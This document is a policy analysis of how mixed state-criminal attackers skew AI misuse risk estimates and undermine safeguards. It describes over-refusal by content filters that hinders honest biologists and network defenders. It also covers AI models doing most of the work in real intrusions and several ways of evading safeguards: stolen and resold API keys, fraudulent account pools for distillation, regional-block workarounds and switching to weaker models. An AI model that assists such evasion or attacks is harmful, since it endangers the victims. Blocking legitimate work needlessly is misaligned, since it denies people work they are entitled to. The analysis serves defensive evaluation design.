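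Hybrids can still distort estimates of uplift. In the example, an analyst who counts attacks would see ten criminal attempts and 0.48 successes a year, and correctly infer an average chance of success of 4.8 per cent. Suppose a trial with ordinary criminals finds that AI raises their chance from 2 to 5 per cent. If the analyst assumes that AI multiplies the average chance by 2.5, it seems to add 0.72 criminal successes a year. If the analyst assumes that it adds three percentage points, the increase seems to be 0.30. The correct figure is 0.47, but the analyst could not learn this from the trial because it included no one with state training.

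SaferAI's ransomware estimate may have a mild form of this problem. The team checked its figures against the $813 million in ransoms that victims worldwide paid in 2024, and its assumptions implied a reasonably close total of about $600 million. This agreement supports the estimate's overall scale, but it doesn't show whether the money all went to ten-person gangs like those in the model or partly to state hackers earning money on the side.

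### Why averages cannot repair a threshold test

Most company frameworks use a yes-or-no test of whether a model gives a particular type of attacker a particular ability, rather than adding up attacks.

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than ten percentage points. In the example, ordinary criminals gain three points, state-trained criminals gain 20, and the average gain is 4.7. The model passes if the developer uses the ordinary or average figure, even though state-trained criminals gain twice the limit. The average chance of success is enough to calculate the expected number of successes in ten attempts, but no attacker in the example gains 4.7 points. To test whether anyone gains too much, the developer has to measure the gain for the attackers who benefit most.

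Greater precision doesn't solve this. Magic's detailed cyber threshold describes an undergraduate attacker with a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this threshold measurable but recommends replacing phrases like "substantial chance" with probabilities. A probability would make the threshold easier to check, but the threshold would still describe only the undergraduate. Magic's biological threshold covers a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent and an expert who could make a novel threat. It is unclear which half applies to a team with some training that needs help to make a known agent.

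A developer could test a hybrid separately, or replace the threshold with a limit on total risk. With a total limit, the developer could average across actor types, but would need an estimate of how often each type attacks.

### Counting the same attack twice

An assessor who knows about hybrids may overcorrect. The simplest mistake is to add a row for state-trained criminals without reducing the ordinary criminals' attempts from ten to nine. In the example, this raises the successes added by AI from 0.68 to 0.71, which hardly matters.

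Counting the hybrids a second time, as a state, is a worse mistake. If an intelligence analyst and a police analyst each supply a list of attacks, the same moonlighter may appear on both. One extra attempt in the states' row, at a state's chance of success, raises the total successes without AI from 0.63 to 1.13 and the successes added by AI from 0.68 to 0.78. Because the mistake mostly inflates the baseline, it also makes AI's share of the danger look smaller.

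Attacks that pass from one group to another are harder to count. The Iranian group Pioneer Kitten broke into networks and then worked with ransomware gangs, so an assessor could assign the resulting harm to Pioneer Kitten, the gangs or both. SaferAI faced this problem when it modelled password theft, which does most of its damage only after someone buys the passwords. It included a rough estimate of the later ransomware damage in that model. Its separate ransomware models assume that the gang breaks in through a software flaw, so the estimates don't overlap. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models in future, so that one model's output becomes another's input. Assessors could also count each attack once, by its final victim, and list everyone who took part.

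### Unequal harm

So far, every successful attack has counted the same. Suppose instead that a novice's success does $1 million of damage, an ordinary criminal's $10 million and a state's $100 million. The hybrids' effect on the risk estimate then depends mostly on what they do once they succeed.

| Damage from one hybrid success | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
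| No hybrids | $7.1 million | $11.3 million | $4.2 million |
| $1 million | $7.2 million | $11.3 million | $4.1 million |
| $10 million | $9.9 million | $15.8 million | $5.9 million |
| $100 million | $36.9 million | $60.8 million | $23.9 million |

Adding state-trained people who collect small ransoms barely changes the estimate. If they instead do as much damage as a state, marginal risk is nearly six times as high as in the version without hybrids. Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise say that a technology has a larger impact if it appeals to someone who is both extremely capable and intent on causing a lot of harm. The usual actor categories assume this combination is rare.

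The most damaging attacks are also the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues ask experts about average damage, but acknowledge that people find it difficult to account for rare disasters in an average. They recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. They also measure harm only in dollars, although they note that attacks on infrastructure could kill people.

### How rare is too rare?

Hybrids may make far fewer than one in ten criminal attempts, and no one seems to have published a figure. In the example, each percentage point of criminal attempts made by hybrids raises the number of successes added by AI by 0.017 a year. Hybrids would therefore need to make 3 per cent of criminal attempts to raise this marginal risk by a tenth, and 30 per cent to double it. At 1 per cent, they would raise it by only about 3 per cent.

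These shares depend heavily on how much AI helps. If AI improved the state-trained criminals' chance of success by five percentage points instead of 20, they would have to make about a quarter of all criminal attempts to raise marginal risk by a tenth.

The sceptic could add that an error of a tenth, or even a third, is trivial when SaferAI's estimate of the number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40. This is a strong argument for ordinary cybercrime, where an assessor with a month to improve a ransomware estimate should probably spend it counting gangs. But a wrong count of criminals makes the estimates of ordinary and state-trained attempts too high or too low together, so it is no reason to test one group rather than the other.

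The objection is much weaker for severe harm. If a successful hybrid attack does $100 million of damage, as in the last row of the damage table, state-trained people need to make only about one in 470 criminal attempts to raise marginal risk by a tenth. To dismiss hybrids, an assessor would have to show that their attempts are rarer than that. Investigators could easily miss one such attack among hundreds of ordinary ones, particularly if the attackers used common criminal tools.

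## Describing attackers by attributes instead of types

Adding a row for state-trained criminals covers one hybrid, but the next mixed case will need another row. Assessors can instead drop the types and give each attacker an *attribute profile*, a set of separate ratings for attributes such as skill, money and time. A contractor and a moonlighter can then have the same skill rating but differ on the rest.

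Most company thresholds already describe attackers by one attribute, skill. But AI models now supply much of the skill an attack needs, so an attacker's own skill may no longer be a good guide to how dangerous they are.

### Skill and risk in 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user did with Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

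The score adds the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because the usual risk formula multiplies its terms, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole result zero. Someone who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a self-spreading attack has no harmful intent, but investigators would still want to know about it. The score ranks cases by how much they should worry defenders, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

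To see how much skill matters, the team removed technical skill from the score and compared skill with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The median user tried 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have suggested a mature and well-funded group.

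High scorers stood out more for using Claude inside a victim's network. Claude helped only 54 users move from one compromised computer to others, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all users. The scoring method may partly explain this gap, because Guru and colleagues say they give such activities the highest risk weight.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. The team saw more low- and medium-skilled users running live operations instead of only preparing for them. They accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

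The low correlation for skill is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic could study only the attackers it caught, and chose those whose activity it could describe in enough detail. The most skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection, and some run their own models. If the sample leaves out many of them, skill will seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general. Anthropic also designed the score and, in this study, didn't check it against the damage victims suffered.

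Adding the components into a total score can also hide an effect of skill. Suppose an expert's attack gets 10 points for the model's contribution and 30 for impact, while a beginner's gets 30 and 10. Both total 40, although the expert did far more damage. If skilled attackers need less help and do more harm, the two effects partly cancel out, and the correlation between skill and total score can be close to zero even though skill makes attackers much more dangerous.

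### Does intent now separate attackers?

One account holder in the study, GTG-1002, reached the maximum score of 100 with only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies GTG-1002 as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude do 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Most of the tools were free and widely available. The group had to check Claude's results, which sometimes listed passwords as working when they were not.

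By September 2026, Anthropic had found other kinds of attackers working in much the same way. The table compares three of them with GTG-1002.

| Operation | Attacker | Aim | Scale | Examples of AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Suspected Chinese state group | Intelligence | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Scanning, breaking in and sorting stolen data |
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group, probably Midnight Blizzard | Military and diplomatic secrets, mostly about Ukraine | More than 20 organisations targeted | Rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it |
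| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Ransoms and data to sell | One breach exposed data from about 200 of a software firm's customers | Exploring unfamiliar networks and extracting data |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Developing an attack on a new WordPress flaw and building a search engine for stolen personal data |

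Anthropic concludes that state groups and smaller criminal groups now differ mainly in intent, because AI gives both access to the same advanced capabilities. It also says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Its best example is the activist, who breached at least 14 organisations alone and avoided paying for the AI by running the campaign for a month on stolen access keys.

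But a count of victims doesn't measure how hard they were to attack. The activist mostly went after political parties, media and think tanks, often through their websites, whereas GTG-1002's targets included government agencies and major technology companies. The Russian group was also more consistently careful to stay hidden than one of the ShinyHunters affiliates, who had AI too but exposed the address of their own server. The Russian group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests to its own servers, and used stolen guest records to help single out people of interest, such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. When it copied victims' WhatsApp messages, it turned off read receipts so they wouldn't notice. Anthropic relied partly on the Russian operator's methods to link the operation to the state, so investigators can evidently still get some clues from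 an attacker's skill.

Intent can also be mixed. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. An analyst who saw only the reports could have taken the affiliate for an honest researcher.

The November 2026 findings in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) support Anthropic on the spread of tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that both criminals and suspected Chinese spies have experimented with AI attack frameworks, including free ones such as PentAGI. Using AI doesn't distinguish attackers from one another either. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's John Hultquist says that all of them probably use it in some way.

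Google also found what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that compares software before and after a security update to work out what the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack on unpatched copies. Google did not name a group or state. Its evidence, comments in Russian and a set of French media, entertainment and education websites, fits a criminal, an activist or a spy. Intent may well be the main difference between such attackers, but investigators can't always observe it.

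The same findings suggest that less skilled attackers still haven't caught up with the most skilled. According to Markovic, Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make attacks easier to detect. That is acceptable to a thief who needs only a few hours, but not to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year. One group linked to China was building its own framework, probably for espionage. Google expects AI attacks to become stealthier, so this difference may not last.

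For a pre-release test, though, the relevant skill is what an attacker has before using the model. An investigator sees the combined work of the person and the model, and may not be able to separate their contributions. An evaluator who recruits participants can measure their skill first and then measure how much the model adds, so skill still belongs in an attribute profile.

### Zhang's six attributes

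Zhang proposes rating attackers on six attributes. Five have five tiers and one has four.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts existing services | Runs own models | Builds automated systems around models | Alters a model's weights | Achieves what experts thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Can plan an approach | Can carry it out and fix problems alone | Has complete mastery and can innovate |
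| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | About 4 to 12 people with an informal leader | 12 to 30 people with set roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | 100 or more people, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Own purpose-built facilities or tools | Large, lasting facilities | – |
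| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang based the money tiers largely on what past attacks cost. A study of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe found that nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The top tier includes the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million. The time tiers combine records of how long terrorists planned attacks and how long hackers stayed in a network before being noticed. Zhang acknowledges that these measure different phases of an attack and treats them only as rough guides.

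Each rating affects the design of a test. For an attacker in the lowest tier of AI skill, evaluators might only use prompts to try to get past the model's safeguards, while for one in the fourth tier, they could retrain the model. Participants can receive hints on steps the attacker would already know, so that those steps don't hold them back. They also need time to get used to the test environment. For a larger organisation, several people could divide the work over many sessions. The infrastructure rating determines which equipment and software evaluators provide, and the money rating determines how much computing they pay for. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models with larger computing budgets succeeded more often at cyber tasks, so a test with a small computing budget can underestimate a well-funded attacker.

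One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has little money. This person already knows the basics, so Zhang suggests testing how well a model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with doctorates instead of undergraduates. Another example is a criminal group of five people with moderate funds and little knowledge of their targets. The test for this group would measure whether the model speeds up research on victims. Both might count as "moderately capable", but a test designed for one would be a poor measure of how much a model helps the other.

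### A novice, a contractor and a moonlighter

The next table applies the scheme to three attackers, though several of the ratings are guesses. The novice is the lone extremist from Amazon's biology scenario, the contractor resembles i-Soon if it had today's AI tools, and the moonlighter resembles the person Symantec suspected of using Chinese espionage tools for extortion.

| Attribute | Novice | Contractor | Moonlighter |
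|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | 1: uses a chatbot | 3: automates attacks (guess) | 3: automates attacks (guess) |
| Domain knowledge | 2: one college course | 4: breaks in unaided | 4: breaks in unaided |
| Organisation | 1: alone | 5: over 100 staff | 1: alone |
| Infrastructure | 1: public resources | 3: own tools | 2: employer's malware |
| Money | 2: $7,500 | 4: a few million dollars (guess) | 2: a few thousand dollars (guess) |
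| Time | 3 or 4: weeks or months | 5: over six months | 2 or 3: days or weeks (guess) |

These profiles help evaluators design tests. To imitate the moonlighter, they could recruit experienced penetration testers, give each an AI agent and a ready-made attack toolkit, and have them work alone for several evenings. Imitating the contractor would require a team with specialised roles and a much larger budget. Amazon's trial gave participants only ten hours, which doesn't match the time listed in the novice's profile.

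A written rating can still be wrong. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer services, but puts them in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. By Zhang's definitions, the first tier seems to fit better. The choice matters because someone who runs a downloaded model can avoid a company's filters, while someone who uses a consumer service has to get past them. Two assessors should therefore rate each profile separately and compare their answers before anyone designs the test.

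The single rating for domain knowledge is also too coarse for teams. A sect with two good microbiologists might rate a 4 for growing a pathogen and a 1 for spreading it. An overall rating of 3 would fit neither stage and would hide the missing skill that a model might supply. A profile should include a separate knowledge rating for each main stage of the attack.

### What the six ratings leave out

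Suppose a state hacker, working alone with the agency's malware, breaks into a foreign ministry on orders. The next evening, the hacker uses the same malware to extort money from a software company. All six ratings could be identical on both evenings, even though the victims differ and the state could call off only the break-in it ordered. i-Soon's profile also stays the same whether police have chosen the target or its staff hope to find a buyer later.

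Zhang deliberately left these differences out. The scheme describes attackers by the capacities that help them cause harm with AI, without mentioning their identity or affiliation. This is reasonable for a test of what a model can do, because a participant with a given skill needs roughly the same help whether the aim is money or revenge. Even so, both of Zhang's worked examples begin with a motive (ideology for the researcher, money for the criminals), which the scheme has nowhere to record. If Anthropic is right that intent is now the main difference between attackers, the scheme omits the attribute that best distinguishes them.

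A format that security analysts already use captures motive better. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025) is the latest edition of a standard for sharing information about cyber threats. According to Zhang, STIX records an attacker's type, role and sophistication separately. The types include criminal, hacker and terrorist. The seven roles include agent, director, independent and sponsor, and sophistication ranges from "none" to "strategic". lmodel, which publishes a machine-readable version of the standard, also lists fields for goals, resources and primary motivation.

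STIX allows an actor to have more than one type. *Threat Actor Label*, which copies wording from an earlier edition, says the types are not mutually exclusive, so someone can be both a disgruntled insider and a spy. An analyst could record Alexsey Belan, the hacker in the Yahoo case, as a criminal by type and an agent by role, with money as a motive, and give the officers who used him the role of director. The entry would show that Belan had a patron without treating him as a state employee.

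The type labels can still bring back the old assumptions. A draft definition on an OASIS mailing list described a "cyberwarrior" as someone with significant resources and training, able to run very sophisticated campaigns, and motivated mainly by dominance. An analyst who chose that label would have made claims about skill, resources and motive at once. STIX is also meant for describing attackers someone has already observed. As Zhang points out, its fields are labels for sharing intelligence, not a scale for designing tests. It has no field for how much an attacker fears punishment.

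### Three fields to add

Zhang's scheme allows for new attributes, so assessors could combine it with the parts of STIX that suit hybrids. They would need at least three more fields: motive, patron and fear of punishment. The patron field should record who chooses the targets and who could stop an attack, because the infrastructure and money ratings already cover what a patron supplies.

| Field | Novice | Contractor | Moonlighter | What it mainly affects |
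|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Mass harm | Profit | Private profit | Choice of victims and damage per success |
| Patron | None | Ministries that choose some targets and buy data from others | A state employer that has not approved the theft | Who can call off an attack |
| Fear of punishment | Arrest | Little at home, more abroad | Arrest, and discovery by the employer | Number of attempts and effort spent on hiding |

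A patron doesn't always remove the fear of punishment, so the two need separate fields. The FSB could protect Belan but not Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada. Fear of punishment can also depend on the size of the attack. The APT41 member who boasted of official protection did not expect it to cover everything, so an assessor might rate this person's fear as low for stealing game currency and high for shutting down a power grid.

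Motive will often be unknown after an attack, as it is for the Changsha group. Investigators should then record it as unknown rather than guess it from the attacker's skill. Assessors planning for future attackers can instead assume a motive and work out what follows from it.

### Choosing which profiles to test

Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, since five have five tiers and one has four. At one trial a week, testing them all would take about 240 years. If the three new fields had four possible answers each, the total would rise to 800,000. Someone therefore has to choose a few to test, and a developer could choose the ones that make its model look safest.

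Assessors can add the new fields without multiplying the number of trials. The fields mostly affect how often people attack, whom they target and how much damage they do, so assessors can include them in the risk estimate without recruiting anyone. Where a field affects the chance of success, graders can often score the same plans twice. For instance, Amazon's security specialists could have judged each plot once for an extremist the police were looking for and once for a group that the local security service protects. Persistence is harder to score from a written plan.

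A developer could write profiles for known attackers and for plausible ones nobody has yet seen, then merge those that would lead to the same test. For example, attackers with budgets of $500 and $5,000 don't need separate profiles for a task that requires only a chatbot subscription. Developers should prioritize attackers who might add the most harm, and include at least one whose only serious weakness is something the model might fix, since such an attacker may gain the most. Four profiles would cover many cases.

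| Test profile | Attackers it could represent |
|---|---|
| A beginner alone with public resources | Lone extremists and amateur activists |
| An experienced person alone with an AI agent | Moonlighters, freelance hackers and skilled activists |
| A trained team that lacks one skill | A sect with microbiologists, or a weapons cell without software engineers |
| A full team of specialists with its own facilities | Large contractors and state programmes |

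The trial by Yu and colleagues, in which experienced penetration testers worked alone with an agent, comes close to the second profile. Anthropic's teams of three come close to the third in theory but not in practice. In biology, a fifth profile would be needed to describe an expert with access to an institution's laboratory.

Cheap automated tests could show whether these choices leave out anything important. Evaluators could change one rating at a time, for example by giving the model ten times the computing budget, and see how much the result changes. A large change would justify another human trial. Developers should also publish their profiles before they test a model, as Zhang recommends, so that they can't pick the most reassuring ones afterwards.

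Assessors will still tend to choose attackers they can easily imagine. SaferAI dropped combinations of attributes that seemed unrealistic, and an undergraduate running an automated search for new software flaws might have seemed unrealistic a few years ago. To counter this, assessors could draw an extra profile at random from all physically possible combinations and reject it only if someone can explain in writing why no such attacker could exist.

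## Identity checks, regional blocks, bans and content filters

Assessors can choose which attackers to test for, but a company that sells a model has to deal with whoever opens an account. A hosted model runs on computers that the company or its cloud partners control, and users reach it over the internet, so the company can check who they are, block whole countries, ban accounts, filter requests and look for patterns across many conversations. Most of these safeguards depend on a guess about the attacker.

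### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a company gives vetted users model capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised on 6 October 2026, has three tiers. For biology, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced in April a specialised model for approved American organisations. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply.

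| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security work and intended use | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on the newest general ones |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Help with malware analysis, incident response and checking flaws |
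| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of security work, and a statement that staff have passed background checks | Help with authorised break-ins and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Help with testing systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | Public benefit, safety oversight and secure access | A model built for biology and drug discovery |

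Identity checks rest on the assumption that people who can prove who they are and what they do for a living are unlikely to attack anyone. The checks probably keep out most novices and gangs, who would have to invent an employer. A hybrid adversary may pass without lying, because their skills and job are real. The company therefore also needs to know what the work is for and who the client is.

A small security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference. A contractor like i-Soon could probably produce all of this if it were based in a country where Anthropic sells its models. The documents would mainly show that its staff knew how to break into computers.

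Anthropic checks the purpose of in-house and government teams partly by asking them to confirm that someone with authority over the systems being tested approves every test in advance. i-Soon's break-in at the New York State Assembly would have violated that rule. But under the published requirements, teams don't have to submit the approvals, so Anthropic would need another way to catch a team that lied.

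The client is harder still to vet. Approval initially covers only work on the applicant's own systems, and a firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of customers must apply again for each service it sells. Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but its published checklist for such services has no question about who the customers are. A firm that won a contract from a foreign intelligence service six months after approval might have no answers on the form to correct.

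OpenAI goes further in its terms for government users. Contractors may use this access only to support the government mission that OpenAI has approved, not for their other business or for offensive operations. This restriction is appropriate for contractors because their behaviour depends so much on who is paying. OpenAI also requires every organisation in the programme to report material changes to its application, and forbids help to sanctioned entities. A dishonest contractor could ignore these rules, but OpenAI could treat that as a breach of contract if it found out.

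Most of the risk lies in approving organisations for access. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95 per cent. Deceiving OpenAI about their intentions therefore gains an individual little of this kind of help, but it gains a registered company, such as a contractor, nearly all of it.

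Moonlighters could also get in through an approved employer. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the checks on individuals, which include a government identity document and, since September, a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account, but it doesn't stop an approved tester from logging in after work to rob someone. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users help a little, because an employer can watch 25 people more closely than 500.

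OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have met all these conditions. The mission requirement works better against a scientist who wants to use a cancer institute's account for work on smallpox. It fails when the institution's real mission is secret, or when a scientist does the approved research and then misuses the results.

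Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme it is setting up with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, its strongest class of models. The first participants have enrolled. A government may know which institutes have links to weapons programmes, and a company can't learn this from a passport. But a government is less likely to judge its own contractors and laboratories neutrally.

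### Regional blocks

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to certain regions. These blocks rely on location as a guide to whom someone works for. Location is a reasonable guide for a Chinese police bureau, but not for Karim Baratov, who broke into email accounts for Russia's FSB from his home in Canada.

The block also depends on the person using an account being the person who opened it. Anthropic found a criminal market that breaks this link. Thieves steal API keys, which let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense, and sell them through brokers to resellers. The resellers offer access to people who can't get it legitimately or want it cheaply. An attack made with a stolen key looks like the work of the customer who owns the key, so a spy, an activist and a thief who buy from the same reseller could all appear to be one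 law-abiding business.

One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers (GTG-50021) sold what it called discounted access to Claude. Its customers got another company's model, and the software they installed stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Some buyers trying to get around a block may therefore get the wrong model and have no privacy.

Another Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) used to steal from hotel booking and financial technology companies, and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data taken from one of them. The criminal then broke into a company that sells AI services, stole its keys to several developers' models and used them to continue attacking that company and others. Within four days, the criminal attacked about thirty more AI companies to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt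 to reach it failed. All the stolen keys came from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

Some people get past a regional block without knowing it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly forward almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude in ten days. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing records of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone handling data for an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. Neither user had tried to deceive Anthropic, and no check on the account holder would have identified them.

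Customers can help reduce the supply of stolen keys. The resellers' keys come mostly from businesses that accidentally expose them in public code, phone apps and websites, where thieves constantly search for them. Anthropic advises companies to guard AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels.

Even when people get around them, regional blocks still give Anthropic grounds to act on a suspicious account without first proving what the user intended. Anthropic could not show that either of the two scientists who were redesigning venoms and toxins meant any harm, but it banned both for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. It can also demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a blocked country, and ban the account if the user doesn't provide it.

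### Bans

A ban works best against someone who has one account, no easy way to get another and an unfinished project, as is true of many novices. A hybrid adversary may have a patron or supplier who can replace the account, or may have obtained what they wanted before the ban.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models, including the group that wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that connected the platform to Claude, and warned governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists were still reaching Claude through other companies' services, and the virus research continued. The scientists did not have to do anything about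 the ban because the platform handled the evasion for them.

Large organisations can keep operating after bans in much the same way. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude's answers without permission to train its own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

A ban can also come too late. When Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform, the intelligence service was already running the platform on local models. Anthropic acted at an earlier stage against S2T's pilot and several influence operations that had not yet found an audience. A ban at that stage may at least delay the project, though a determined team could finish it with another model.

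Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a ban can achieve. Suppose a team of experienced hackers has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a target without AI, 25 per cent with the best model it can download and 30 per cent with a hosted one. A perfectly enforced ban from the hosted model lowers the team's chance from 30 to 25 per cent. A novice might have a 1 per cent chance without AI, 2 per cent with a downloaded model, because setting it up is too hard, and 8 per cent with the hosted one. The ban removes most of the novice's gain from AI but only a quarter of the team's. Hybrids with their own engineers will usually resemble the team more than the novice.

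Identity checks, regional blocks and filters only restrict people who use a provider's own service, and people who evade them can make a model's abilities available outside that service. Anthropic says seven Chinese developers have run covert campaigns since February to train models on Claude's answers. It found in its own research that a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards did not carry over. If a developer releases such a model's weights, people who never had an Anthropic account can use the copied abilities.

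### Content filters

A content filter blocks requests or answers based on what they contain. It depends less on who is asking than the other safeguards do, because detailed instructions for making a pathogen more harmful look much the same whether the user is an extremist, a contractor or a professor.

The best example is the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report, who used Claude from a blocked region under a concealed identity. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block work on making potential pandemic viruses more dangerous, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got much less help than a stronger model would have given. The filters limited this help even though the regional block had failed, and nobody had to work out whether the researcher was a civilian, a state employee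 or both. Anthropic is judging its own safeguard here, but its estimate fits what it has published about those models' abilities.

A content filter can be designed around one category of actor. In 2025, Anthropic's tests showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company therefore aimed its filters mainly at novices, which is why they did so little to stop the venom and toxin projects. The grant application on smallpox-family viruses also got through because it focused on weakening them.

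By 2026 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help experts. It released newer models, notably Claude Fable 5, with filters that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology. The company had in effect stopped assuming that the threat came from beginners. The filters close much of the gap that skilled hybrids could exploit, but they also block many more honest scientists, who ask the same advanced questions.

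Anthropic says that its Fable models block professional queries about biology and drug development, and that biologists and chemists must for now use its weaker Opus models. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted this way by roughly 85 per cent. If so, many of the earlier diversions were probably avoidable, though the figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests the looser filter now lets through. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI also pays for some developers of biological defences to use its specialised model, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

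Safeguards against misuse may hinder network defenders more than criminals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. To find out whether a flaw is serious, a defender often has to write an attack that exploits it, which is also what a criminal would ask for. Defenders can apply for trusted access, but Anthropic is currently taking longer than its two-week target to decide on Red Team applications because of high demand. Criminals who use a stolen key or a downloaded model avoid this wait.

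The case for broad filters is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A single biological attack could kill a great many people, most biologists never need to make a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do can wait for approval more easily than a hospital whose network is under attack. In cybersecurity, strict filters make more sense for requests that defenders rarely need. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic now blocks individual requests for ransomware development and mass data theft on its most capable models, and requires users to go through its verification programme for riskier work that defenders also do.

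People blocked by a filter can also switch to another model. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of a Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker. The biology platform likewise used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A filter protects the public less when another developer offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

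Anthropic concludes that a filter alone can't both permit beneficial biology and prevent harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access. Trusted access would deal with anonymous users and resellers, but it would do less about an established scientist with a legitimate post who secretly intends harm, the hybrid most likely to pass the identity check. To stop that person, the filter has to keep blocking the most dangerous work after approval.

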